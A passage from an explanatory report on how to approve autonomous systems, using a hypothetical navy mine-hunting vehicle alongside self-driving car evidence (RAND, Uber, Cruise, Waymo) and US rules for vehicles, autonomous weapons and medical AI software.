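| Silt from ferries | Experiments to measure its effect, then a live test | No experiments yet | The vehicle stops, and divers search |
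| Passing vessels | 300 encounters at a safe distance | 300 | 60 encounters in the busy harbour, then a review |

The vehicle's score on mud, 33 out of 40 (82.5%), is better than the divers' average, but a vehicle no better than the divers would do at least that well about 18% of the time. The navy could run a new, larger test with the number of mines fixed beforehand. It should not keep repeating the 40-mine test until the vehicle passes, because a vehicle that only matched the divers would have about a 36% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

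The limit of 60 encounters with vessels comes from the table based on the work of Bishop and colleagues. The navy is 50% confident that the vehicle's collision avoidance has no dangerous faults. Given that confidence and 300 safe encounters, there is a 95% chance that the next 60 (0.2 × 300) will all be safe. With a flat prior, the chance would be 83% (300/360). If all 60 are safe, the next limit is 72. If the vehicle comes too close to a vessel, the navy suspends its permission and investigates.

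The calculation assumes that working ferries behave like the test boats. Ferry captains follow a timetable instead of a test plan, so the navy keeps a safety launch beside the vehicle for the first 60 encounters and records those separately from the other 300.

Separate permissions also work only if someone knows which condition the vehicle is in. Before each search, the navy maps the seabed and marks the areas of sand. During the tests, the team checks whether the vehicle and its operators notice when it has crossed onto mud or entered silt. Where they cannot tell, the divers do the search.

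## What are the costs of moving too early and of waiting too long?

If a navy approves its mine-hunting vehicle too early, ships may hit mines that divers would have found, but if it waits too long, they may hit mines that the vehicle would have found. People are more likely to notice the harm from approving it too early, because the navy will investigate the vehicle when it misses a mine. When a diver misses one, few people will ask whether the navy had a better vehicle it wasn't using.

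Self-driving cars provide the most evidence about the risks of moving too early or waiting too long, because human drivers kill tens of thousands of Americans a year and developers have taken very different approaches.

### The case against waiting

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes how Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared rules for when the public may buy self-driving cars. One rule allows sales once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver, while stricter rules require 75% or 90%. They tested the rules in 500 imagined futures, which differed in how quickly people bought the cars, how quickly the cars improved, how much people travelled and how safe ordinary cars became.

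Over the long run, waiting never saved more lives than the permissive rule. The totals were sometimes similar, but in the worst case waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths. The permissive rule also saved more lives in the short run in most of the futures. This table shows two of those futures.

| | Release when slightly safer | Release when nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
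| Cars are about 90% safer than human drivers | By 2035 | From the start |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The key assumption is that cars improve faster once many people use them. Small test fleets rarely encounter unusual situations, while a large fleet would encounter them every day, and engineers could use each case to improve every car. According to Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, Kalra compares this to letting new human drivers on the road so that they can become good ones. Waiting did about as well as early release only if the cars improved rapidly without widespread use, which the researchers considered implausible.

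Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, explain that how fast automated cars improve and how fast people buy them are figures supplied by users rather than predicted by the model, which calculates the resulting deaths. Agreement across 500 futures therefore shows that the conclusion holds for many combinations of assumptions, but it is not evidence that the assumptions are right. A critic quoted by Medical Xpress (2017) called the analysis "deeply speculative", partly because there was no agreed way to compare the cars with human drivers.

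RAND also discloses that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a robotics start-up, and had worked on Google's driverless cars. It says that neither he nor the companies influenced the report.

### Where the saved lives come from

A simplified version of the calculation shows which assumptions matter most. Let *D* be the number of people who would die in a year if humans did all the driving, *a* the share of miles that autonomous cars drive, and *s* how much safer they are. Then

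lives saved in a year = *D* × *a* × *s*

If *D* is 37,000, roughly the number of deaths on American roads in 2016, the cars save 370 lives a year when they drive a tenth of all miles and are 10% safer. They save about 26,600 when they drive 80% of miles and are 90% safer.

The next table adds two shorter waits, assuming that use and safety both rise steadily between the dates in RAND's two futures and that *D* stays the same. In both, as in RAND's later release, the cars account for 80% of miles after 30 years instead of 40, because buyers adopt safer cars more quickly.

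| Cars go on sale | Safety at release | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10% better, rising to 90% by 2035 | 780,000 |
| 2025 | 90% better | 800,000 |
| 2030 | 90% better | 670,000 |
| 2040 | 90% better | 400,000 |

The totals are lower than RAND's, mainly because this version leaves out growth in travel. But releasing the cars in 2020 again saves almost twice as many lives as releasing them in 2040. Only about 7% of the lives saved by the early release come from the first 15 years, while the cars are still improving. Even if the cars started out 10% more dangerous than human drivers, the total would fall by less than 1%, as long as they became 90% safer by 2035.

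The length of the wait matters far more than the cars' safety on the first day. In this version, waiting saves more lives only if developers can make the cars nearly perfect within about six years without selling them. RAND's researchers expected this to take much longer because they thought cars needed wide use to improve.

### The case for caution

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, answer this argument in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024). They agree that self-driving cars should cause no more harm overall than human drivers, but they object to treating that as enough to justify release.

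Nobody can measure a 10% reduction in deaths before release, because a test fleet cannot drive nearly enough miles. So a rule that allows release when a car is 10% safer in practice allows it when the developer predicts that the car will be 10% safer. RAND acknowledged in testimony that there was no proven, practical way to determine a car's safety before widespread use. Koopman and Widen want developers to follow the industry's own safety standards first, as makers of other life-critical technology do.

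Comparing self-driving cars with the average driver can also make a bad computer driver look safe. Koopman and Widen imagine self-driving cars that have 10% fewer deaths than the rest of traffic, but only because they have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The same cars would be even safer with a person driving, so the computer would be the worse driver even though its cars met the standard of 10% fewer deaths.

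Total deaths can also fall while the risk to some people rises. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines robotaxis that never kill a passenger but triple the risk to pedestrians. In 2022, 7,522 pedestrians died on American roads. If that number tripled and nobody else died, total deaths would fall from about 40,000 to about 22,600. Pedestrians would have good reason to object, even though this 44% improvement is far beyond RAND's lower threshold.

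Early release can also put today's road users at risk mostly for the benefit of future ones. This happens if today's self-driving cars are more dangerous than human drivers but help engineers build safer ones. Koopman and Widen call the decision to release such cars ethically controversial. They also ask how much to discount the future benefit because it may never arrive. The simplified calculation leaves out this discount.

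Finally, a fleet shares its software, so one bad update or one large power cut could cause many serious crashes at once.

Koopman wants self-driving cars to meet several minimum requirements, including causing no more harm overall than human drivers, not substantially increasing the risk to any identifiable group, and driving defensively as well as a competent professional does. Once a car meets them all, he sees no reason to hold it back for further improvement.

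### What if the public turns against the technology?

RAND's researchers also worried about moving too soon. Groves told reporters that if people were unprepared for deaths involving the first cars, the technology might be put "on ice for 20 years". Kalra thought such a backlash could cause the greatest loss of life, and that the right threshold probably lay between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had raised the same concern about releasing cars not yet as safe as human drivers.

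Suppose that a backlash would leave the country no better off than if the cars had gone on sale in 2040, and that releasing nearly perfect cars in 2030 would avoid one. In the simplified calculation, the 2020 release would then save fewer lives on average than the 2030 release if it had more than about a 29% chance of causing a backlash.

The public may expect much more than a 10% improvement. Koopman and Widen cite a study by Liu and colleagues, which found that people might tolerate cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, a 75% to 80% reduction in risk. A broadly acceptable goal would be a hundredfold improvement.

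RAND treats the public's reaction mainly as something that could delay a beneficial technology, but Koopman thinks the public often has a legitimate safety complaint. If robotaxis repeatedly drive past stopped school buses, better publicity about the average crash rate will not fix the fault that worries parents.

### Uber's test car in Arizona

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed 49-year-old Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, had an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary.

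The car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software repeatedly changed how it classified her, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture*. Koopman and Widen add that the software was built on the assumption that pedestrians would cross only at official crossings. Uber also kept the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking switched off whenever its system was driving, according to ETSC's *“Inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash* (2019).

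The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major US transport accidents, found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was looking at her phone throughout the trip. It also found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised operators weakly and failed to deal with their complacency, and it attributed these failures to an inadequate safety culture. It listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired as other factors. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of the company's decisions, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

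The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received supervised probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and faced no criminal charge. Koopman and Widen use the case to illustrate a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest person takes the blame for a badly designed system. They accept that test drivers should be held responsible for not doing their job, but argue that Uber's working conditions and immature software made such a crash likely sooner or later, whoever the driver was.

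A strict rule about when to sell self-driving cars would not have protected Herzberg, because Uber was only testing its car. Developers who delay sales still have to improve their cars, and if they do it on public roads, other people share the risk. The crash doesn't support the case for early release either, because Uber could have tested its software on the same streets while supervising its operators much more closely and making sure that the car had a working emergency brake.

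### Cruise's collision in San Francisco

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had gone further and was running cars with no one at the wheel. On 2 October 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw them into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged them and probably injured them further. Cruise stopped its driverless operations that month. The Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes, according to *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026).

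A company that counted only crashes its car started might leave this one out, even though its car probably made the injuries worse. Koopman and Widen argue that safety figures should include every crash, whoever was at fault, and that engineers should consider the harm a car might do after an emergency stop as well as before it.

The collision does not show whether Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers overall. Teoh and colleagues identified 41 driverless Cruise crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. They judged that the Cruise car was or might have been the main contributor in nine. They could not calculate a crash rate because only Waymo published the mileage they needed, so outsiders could not tell whether stopping the programme had removed cars that were safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

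The collision also did not stop the whole technology. Waymo's cars covered about 50 million miles without a human driver between 2021 and 2024, about four-fifths of them in 2024, the year after Cruise stopped. But the public still distrusts self-driving cars. Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026) describes fierce opposition to them and cites a survey in which 13% of American drivers would trust one to carry them and 61% would be afraid to ride in one. Waymo might have expanded faster or faced less resistance if the two crashes had not happened.

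### Waymo's gradual expansion

Waymo opened its robotaxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and increased its mileage in each. In Phoenix, its cars drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. Until the end of 2024, they drove without a human driver only on surface streets, not freeways.

Waymo's newest comparison with human drivers covers more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. There are still so few serious crashes that chance can affect the 95% figure. Waymo's data through March 2026 show 47 fewer such crashes, a 94% reduction, which implies about three where human drivers would have had 50.

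Waymo produced this analysis itself. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who calculated the human crash rates behind its comparisons in *Benchmarks for Retrospective ADS Crash Rate Analysis* (2023), also worked for the company. Quartz (2026) reports that the research has gone through peer review and includes a collaboration with the insurer Swiss Re, but that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance.

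The study by Teoh and colleagues is a useful check because insurers fund the institute that published it. The researchers read hundreds of crash reports that companies had sent to the federal government and left out crashes too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. They then compared Waymo's rate for the remaining crashes with human drivers' rate of police-reported crashes on similar types of road in the same areas and years. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a margin of error running from 60% to 75%. The check is not fully independent, because the companies supplied the mileage and the crash descriptions.

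The results also varied by city.

| City | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers | Waymo crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 31 |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 6 |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 25 |
| Austin | 3% higher | 2 |

Two crashes in Austin are far too few to show that Waymo was worse there. San Francisco's figure is based on more data and is much less impressive than the overall figure, so a new city should not assume it will match the average.

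Waymo's advantage in injuries comes partly from carrying fewer people. The car was empty in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted. Having fewer people at risk is a real benefit, but it gives regulators little evidence of how well the car drives. The study also recorded only three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above that of human drivers, with a margin of error from 62% below the human rate to almost four times that rate. This estimate is too uncertain to show whether the cars shifted risk to cyclists. Waymo's own analysis of 56.7 million miles reports an 82% reduction in crashes that injured cyclists.

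A fleet with a good average safety record can still have faults in particular situations. In 2026, the NTSB began investigating a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Regulators use recalls to correct specific faults, such as Koopman's example of robotaxis that drive into floodwater. A recall can be justified even if the fleet as a whole is safer than human drivers, but one recall is weak evidence that the whole fleet should stop. Koopman thinks no company yet has enough data for a statistically credible conclusion about deaths.

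Waymo followed neither of the policies that RAND compared. It did not wait until its cars were nearly perfect everywhere, or sell them to anyone who wanted one as soon as they were slightly better than people. An earlier study had found a 64% lower crash rate for Google's self-driving cars, Waymo's predecessors, in 2017, before the public service began. Those cars usually had a trained person ready to take over, so the lower rate cannot be credited to the software alone. But it suggests that developers can achieve well over a 10% improvement on human drivers through supervised testing.

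Waymo's cars may also have improved as they drove more. According to Teoh and colleagues, the company's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. This fits RAND's assumption, but the 2023 rate was based on only 16 crashes, and the mix of cities changed between the two years.

### Ship's officers who want crews to stay aboard

Professionals who work beside autonomous systems can also want a slower pace. Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik analysed written answers from 1,009 captains and mates on Norwegian ships and sorted their views on the safety of self-navigating ships into 12 themes, according to the Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad.

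Many officers asked who would evacuate passengers, maintain equipment or deal with a total loss of power on a ship with no crew. One did not want to meet an autonomous ship in waves over four metres unless it changed course for the weather as human crews do. Officers also asked for gradual introduction, long trials with crew aboard, and critical safety reviews of shipowners' proposals by outside experts.

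The subject is pressing in Norway, where the road authority has required the autonomous ferries planned for the Lavik–Oppedal crossing from autumn 2026 to operate with as little human intervention as possible. Aalberg suggests some officers may be sceptical because parts of the industry seem to place little value on their expertise.

The officers' answers are useful for identifying hazards to test, but they don't show how often autonomous ships would fail. The officers also have an interest in keeping their jobs, which is a reason to check their claims about evacuations and heavy seas, but not to dismiss them.

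Such reluctance is reasonable when it concerns a condition the tests did not cover or a job the machine would leave undone. A captain has good reason to doubt how a ferry will behave in four-metre waves if every trial took place in calm water, but less reason if the ferry then handles such waves better than experienced crews do. Another officer wanted new systems to be almost free of faults. If the autonomous ferry already has fewer accidents than crewed ferries in the same conditions, that demand could keep passengers on the crewed ferries, where they are less safe.

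Keeping a crew aboard is useful only if the crew can still act. To the researchers' surprise, many officers worried most about losing their skills, and one said that crews were becoming dull because they expected an alarm for everything. A captain who watches a ferry dock itself a thousand times may be in much the same position as Uber's operator. A long trial should therefore include regular manual docking and emergency drills, so that the crew keeps the skills that make the trial safer.

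### How much exposure does learning require?

Engineers can sometimes learn how a system performs in difficult conditions without anyone relying on it. The navy could send its vehicle through a silty harbour and then have divers search the same area as usual. Engineers would learn which mines the vehicle missed, and the divers' search would still protect ships, though the navy would have to pay for both searches.

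This method works less well for avoiding ferries, because the vehicle has to be in their way. Cars have the same problem. Engineers can run driving software in the background while a person drives and check whether it recognises a cyclist, but, as with recorded data, they cannot find out how the cyclist would have reacted to the software's choices. RAND's assumption is therefore more convincing for dealing with other people than for recognising objects.

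Encountering rare situations also takes many miles. A situation that arises once in ten million miles had less than a 1% chance of occurring during Waymo's 74,000 miles in Phoenix in 2020, but about an 88% chance during its 20.9 million miles there in 2024. A small fleet would miss most of these situations, though it could still expose common faults while few people were at risk.

Developers can also limit risk by driving slowly, avoiding bad weather and supervising their operators well, but a company that tests only on dry days will not learn how its cars behave on wet roads.

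### Who bears the risk?

An early robotaxi launch gives the company data and revenue but may expose pedestrians to risk without benefiting them. Koopman and Widen also worry that companies might test immature cars in poorer areas, where injured residents would probably receive less compensation. The lower payouts would give companies a financial reason to put the greatest risk on the people least able to bear it.

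Supporters of early release can reply that pedestrians never agreed to share the road with drunk or distracted drivers either. If a self-driving car is already safer than human drivers for both pedestrians and passengers, keeping it off the road exposes pedestrians to more danger without their consent. This argument is strong when there is good evidence that the car is safer for both groups.

The argument is much weaker when a car is more dangerous today but its developer expects it to improve. The people it kills in its first year would not be the ones it saves later, and it might never improve. A developer who wants to learn from such a car should keep it on a closed track or have someone at the wheel who can stop it.

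## Who approves each step, and what is tested again after a change?

Officials who approve autonomous systems have to decide what evidence to demand, whose judgement to accept and what to do when the developer changes the software. US authorities have made these decisions differently for self-driving vehicles, weapons and medical devices.

### California's permits for self-driving vehicles

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means offering the vehicles or rides in them to the public. It overhauled its rules on 28 April 2026, as California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains. Manufacturers must test with a safety driver before testing without one, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California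 Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. Most vehicles must complete 50,000 miles of testing for each level of driverless authorisation. Heavy trucks, which the state previously barred, need 500,000, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

Testing over these distances can expose common faults but can't establish that the vehicles are safe. At the human injury rate that Kalra and Paddock used, a fleet ten times as dangerous as human drivers would have about a two-in-three chance of covering 50,000 miles without injuring anyone. The chance would fall to about 2% over 500,000 miles. The DMV therefore needs other evidence. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) reports that the new rules set stricter requirements for the manufacturer's safety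 case (its assurance case for safety).

The DMV also requires a special permit for anyone who drives an autonomous vehicle remotely, but a remote assistant, who helps the vehicle without driving it, needs only an ordinary driving licence. The DMV had originally proposed permits for both. Robotaxi companies must also satisfy the state's Public Utilities Commission, whose separate requirements did not change.

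The DMV can suspend a company's permits, as it did with Cruise's after the 2023 collision. The new rules also require companies to report more data and allow emergency geofencing, according to S&P Global's *California DMV adopts comprehensive autonomous vehicle rules for light- and heavy-duty fleets*. Geofencing uses an electronic boundary to keep vehicles out of an area, such as the streets around a fire, so officials can deal with a local danger without taking a whole fleet off the road.

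### Weapons that choose their own targets

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09), issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the under secretary for policy, and the under secretary for research and engineering must approve such a weapon before formal development. The vice chairman, the under secretary for policy, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must then approve it before it enters service.

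The officials expect thorough checks of hardware and software, realistic tests and an analysis of unplanned behaviour. But they all work for the department that wants the weapon, and no outside regulator can suspend their approval. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review for "urgent military need". Congress has since required the department to report each waiver within 30 days, with its reasons and likely duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

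Outsiders have little evidence of how strict the review is. The department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Breaking Defense earlier quoted a statement implying that the department had not yet required the review for any weapon. That could mean that no weapon had needed the review or that the department had waived it for those that did.

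The harbour vehicle would not need this review if it only searched for mines, though the Department of Defense recommends applying the same principles to unarmed systems. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should also include software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Otherwise officials might examine an armed drone closely but pay less attention to the program that chooses its targets.

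The directive is also due to change, which may alter the requirements described here. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, dated 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and ordered annual reviews to keep up with advances in AI. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that a hurried revision could put soldiers and allies at risk. He asked how the department would protect them if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement over the use of force.

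### Advance plans for medical software

Makers of medical devices generally have to apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a significant change, according to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*. This is a problem for makers of AI software, who may want to retrain it several times a year, so the FDA lets them include a "predetermined change control plan" in the original application.

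The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a company's plan describe the intended changes, explain how the company will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application for each one.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. It plans to retrain the software for a new type of scanner and test each new version on 1,000 images from five hospitals. It will release a new version only if that version finds at least 95% of the pneumonia cases and performs no worse on the older scanners. The FDA judges this plan before seeing any results, and the company later checks whether each new version passes. If the company also wants the software to look for tumours, it has to apply again, because the plan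 does not cover that.

Agreeing on the pass mark beforehand makes it harder for a company to lower its standards after a disappointing result. But the company still judges its own test, and the FDA has to foresee which side effects to check for. For example, if the plan did not require separate results for children, the new version could get worse at diagnosing them and still pass.

| | California vehicles | US autonomous weapons | US medical devices |
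|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for approval | Test miles with a safety driver, then without one, and a safety case | Test results and analysis, before development and before use | An application, which can include a plan for later changes |
| Who judges it | The DMV, with a separate commission for robotaxis | Senior officials in the department that will use the weapon | The FDA, with the maker checking each planned update |
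| How permission can end | The DMV suspends the permit | The department withdraws the weapon | The FDA can order a recall or, for some devices, withdraw approval |

California's process has an outside judge and a clear order of steps, while the FDA's method is the most practical for frequent updates. A navy could borrow from both by having an outsider run the tests for each planned change to its harbour vehicle.

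### How an assurance case works

The Department of Defense recommends that developers build an assurance case by dividing a broad claim, such as "the vehicle is safe", into smaller claims that evidence can support. They then explain how the evidence supports each claim and list possible "defeaters", facts that would make the argument fail. Here is a small part of a case for the harbour vehicle, using its earlier test results.

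| Part of the case | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | On flat sand in this harbour, the vehicle finds more mines than divers do |
| Evidence | The vehicle found 58 of 60 dummy mines on sand, and divers find 85% |
| Argument | The software, sand and mines in the real search are like those in the test, so the vehicle should do about as well |
| Defeater | A winter storm covers some of the sand with mud |

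After the storm, the test result is still correct, but it no longer supports the claim where mud now lies. The navy can deal with this defeater by mapping the seabed again after every storm. An enemy that starts using plastic mines, which might return a weaker echo than the dummies, would be harder to deal with. Until the navy has tested the vehicle on such mines, it should limit the claim to the mine types it has tested.

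Writing the safety argument down exposes assumptions that a list of test results might hide. A good assurance case for Uber's test car would have had to state its assumption that pedestrians cross only at official crossings, and a reviewer could easily have objected that people also cross elsewhere.

Assurance cases take a lot of work, and the Department acknowledges that it is hard to derive an overall level of confidence from one. Developers also have little reason to search thoroughly for defeaters in the case for their own product, so an outside reviewer should look for them too.

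An example in the Department's guidebook suggests how much such a reviewer might find. After a project to flight-test an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network had gone through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, experts examined its plans using system-theoretic process analysis. This method considers how each command could cause harm if it is given, not given, given too early or too late, or continued for too long. The experts found 50 safety-critical issues that the mandatory processes had missed, including unclear procedures for handing control between the human and the software. The team made 49 changes to its test procedures before flying. Nobody knows how many of the issues would have caused an accident.

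### Licensing one task at a time

An assurance case for everything a system might do would be enormous. Task-based certification narrows the case by approving a system for particular tasks in particular conditions. Similarly, a flying school lets a student fly alone in good weather before allowing the student to carry passengers.

To certify a system for a complex task, testers divide the task into smaller ones, create realistic scenarios for each, and measure results such as accuracy, speed and safety. They can then approve the tasks that the system does well while engineers work on the others. The harbour vehicle's first licence might allow it to search flat sand in silt-free water, with a safety launch alongside, using the software version that passed the test. With such a licence, the navy gets a useful machine sooner, and operators know which results they have reason to trust.

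The comparison with a student has limits. An examiner can judge a human driver in under an hour because someone who drives well on 20 streets will probably drive well on another. A learned controller can pass for the wrong reason, like the stop-sign detector that was responding to the colour red. Its test should therefore include more variety than a human's, and its licence should cover a narrower range of conditions.

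Testing tasks separately can also miss problems that arise when the system does two at once. The harbour vehicle might find nearly every mine in an empty harbour and avoid every boat in a test without mines. But in a busy harbour, it might swerve around a ferry, rejoin its search lane 40 metres further on and leave a strip of seabed unsearched. Before the navy certifies it for both tasks together, testers need to send boats across its path while it searches for mines. The Department warns that realistic scenarios take time to design, and that examiners may have to use their own judgement when a task involves complex decisions.

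### Continuous testing and fixed gates

US military projects have traditionally tested systems in separate phases. Researchers test the technology, the contractor tests the product, government engineers test it again, and then military units try it in realistic operations. The results mainly inform a few major decisions. The Department of Defense now wants testing to continue from the earliest design work until the system leaves service, and each result to inform the next change.

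Testers who arrive late may find faults when they are expensive to fix. They may also be unable to find out why an autonomous system made a mistake if its designers did not build in a way to record its decisions. Engineers can use early live tests to correct a simulator before they rely on it for important design choices. And if developers update the software every week or even every day, a large test at the end may cover a version that nobody uses any more.

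The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, has also recommended involving testers earlier, testing in repeated rounds and getting regular advice from users. The department fully agreed with seven of the GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

Continuous testing makes it harder to know what officials have approved. The harbour vehicle's test on sand takes at least 20 days, so if engineers update the software every week, no version will finish it. Each update might look too small to need a full review, but after 30 of them the navy could be using a vehicle very different from the one it approved. With a fixed gate, the team has to stop changing the software long enough to test it, and someone has a clear chance to refuse permission.

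The Department warns that the speed and quality of testing conflict. Testers have to report early enough to influence the design, but their conclusions must still be credible. If the Department releases an update with faults they missed, the people who use the system bear the risk.

Independent testers are useful because they don't have to meet the developer's deadline. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed embarrassingly in tests, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from POGO, which campaigns for government oversight. The office oversees realistic tests of weapons before they enter service.

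In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink from 94 staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that some of the office's work was redundant and interfered with getting the best weapons to troops quickly. Former senior officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* that the cuts might speed up deliveries but risked the loss of independent oversight. Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* argues that faulty weapons will eventually cost far more than the $300 million the change was supposed to save.

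A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The lack of expertise is a particular concern for autonomous systems, because a tester who does not understand how a neural network can fail may not know which conditions to try.

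The department is also planning a new command for autonomous warfare. Under Project Agincourt, which Hegseth created on 30 September 2026, a small Pentagon office would design a faster way to buy and test autonomous systems. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a military task force is expected to run operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would create a similar command with authority over operational testing. Putting testers and users in one organisation should help them share information quickly. But testers may find it harder to fail a system if their commander is also responsible for getting it into service.

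A navy can test continuously and still have gates. Engineers could work on the software every day but freeze one version every three months for the full test. Ships would use only versions that had passed. If engineers had to repair a dangerous fault sooner, the navy could release the repair after a shorter test and limit the vehicle to its safest tasks until the full test was complete.

### When an update changes the right habits

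An update can make an autonomous system better on average but worse in the conditions where people have learned to trust it. Suppose, in another invented example, that half the objects in a harbour lie on sand and half on mud. The vehicle correctly labels 95% of the objects on sand but only 70% of those on mud. Its operators have learned to accept its labels on sand and to send divers to check every object on mud. The divers label 90% of those correctly, so the team gets 92.5% right overall.

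Engineers then retrain the vehicle to do better on mud. Its score there rises to 97%, but its score on sand falls to 80%.

| | Vehicle alone | Team that checks mud | Team that checks sand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 82.5% | 92.5% | 80% |
| After the update | 88.5% | 85% | 93.5% |

The developer could truthfully announce that the vehicle had improved by six percentage points, but the team's score would fall by 7.5 points if the operators kept checking only the objects on mud. That habit was right for the old version, and they would have no reason to change it unless someone told them that the vehicle now performed differently on sand.

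A new location can cause the same trouble without any change to the software. Operators in the home harbour may have learned to expect silt after a ferry passes. In a port with a rocky bottom, ferries may stir up very little, but heavy rain may wash silt down the river. An operator who watches only the ferries will miss this silt. The local ferry captains will not know how the vehicle behaves, so the record of safe encounters at home may not apply there.

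### What to test again

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires testers to confirm that changes to a weapon's software have not weakened its critical safety features. They must also look for new operating states, such as modes for searching or returning to base. Each new state needs its own tests, and a change to the rules for switching between states may require another operational test of the whole system. If engineers added a state in which the harbour vehicle waits on the bottom while a ferry passes, testers would need to check that it waits safely and can still return to base if its battery runs low while waiting.

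This approach suits software with clearly defined modes. It is less reliable for neural networks, because retraining can change how a vehicle searches without adding or removing any state. After retraining a mine detector, the navy should test it on every type of seabed, including those where the old version did well.

Some changes need less retesting. The Department of Defense recommends "code isolation", which means separating safety-critical software from the rest so that a fault in one part can't spread to another. If the program that formats the harbour vehicle's reports cannot affect its steering, a new report layout does not require another 300 encounters with boats. But engineers cannot divide a neural network in this way if all its weights affect every decision. A change to the display could also cause harm if a tired operator misreads the new layout.

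The Pentagon has separate rules for changes that AI tools write. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, since 8 September 2026, a person has had to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. Developers must also record which AI models helped write or test the software. Human review can catch mistakes in ordinary code, but a neural network still needs testing.

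The table below applies these principles to the harbour vehicle. It also suggests what to tell the people who work with it.

| Change | What to test again | What to tell people |
|---|---|---|
| New report layout | Whether operators read the reports correctly, and whether the new code is really isolated | What has moved and what the new symbols mean |
| Retrained mine detector | Detection on every type of bottom, then a combined test with boats | Success rates before and after, and which results now need checking |
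| New sonar | The hardware, the simulator's model of it, and all detection tests | How the new sonar fails and what its failures look like |
| New harbour | Local seabed and water conditions, and supervised encounters with local boats | Operators: which familiar warning signs no longer apply. Ferry crews: how the vehicle will behave |
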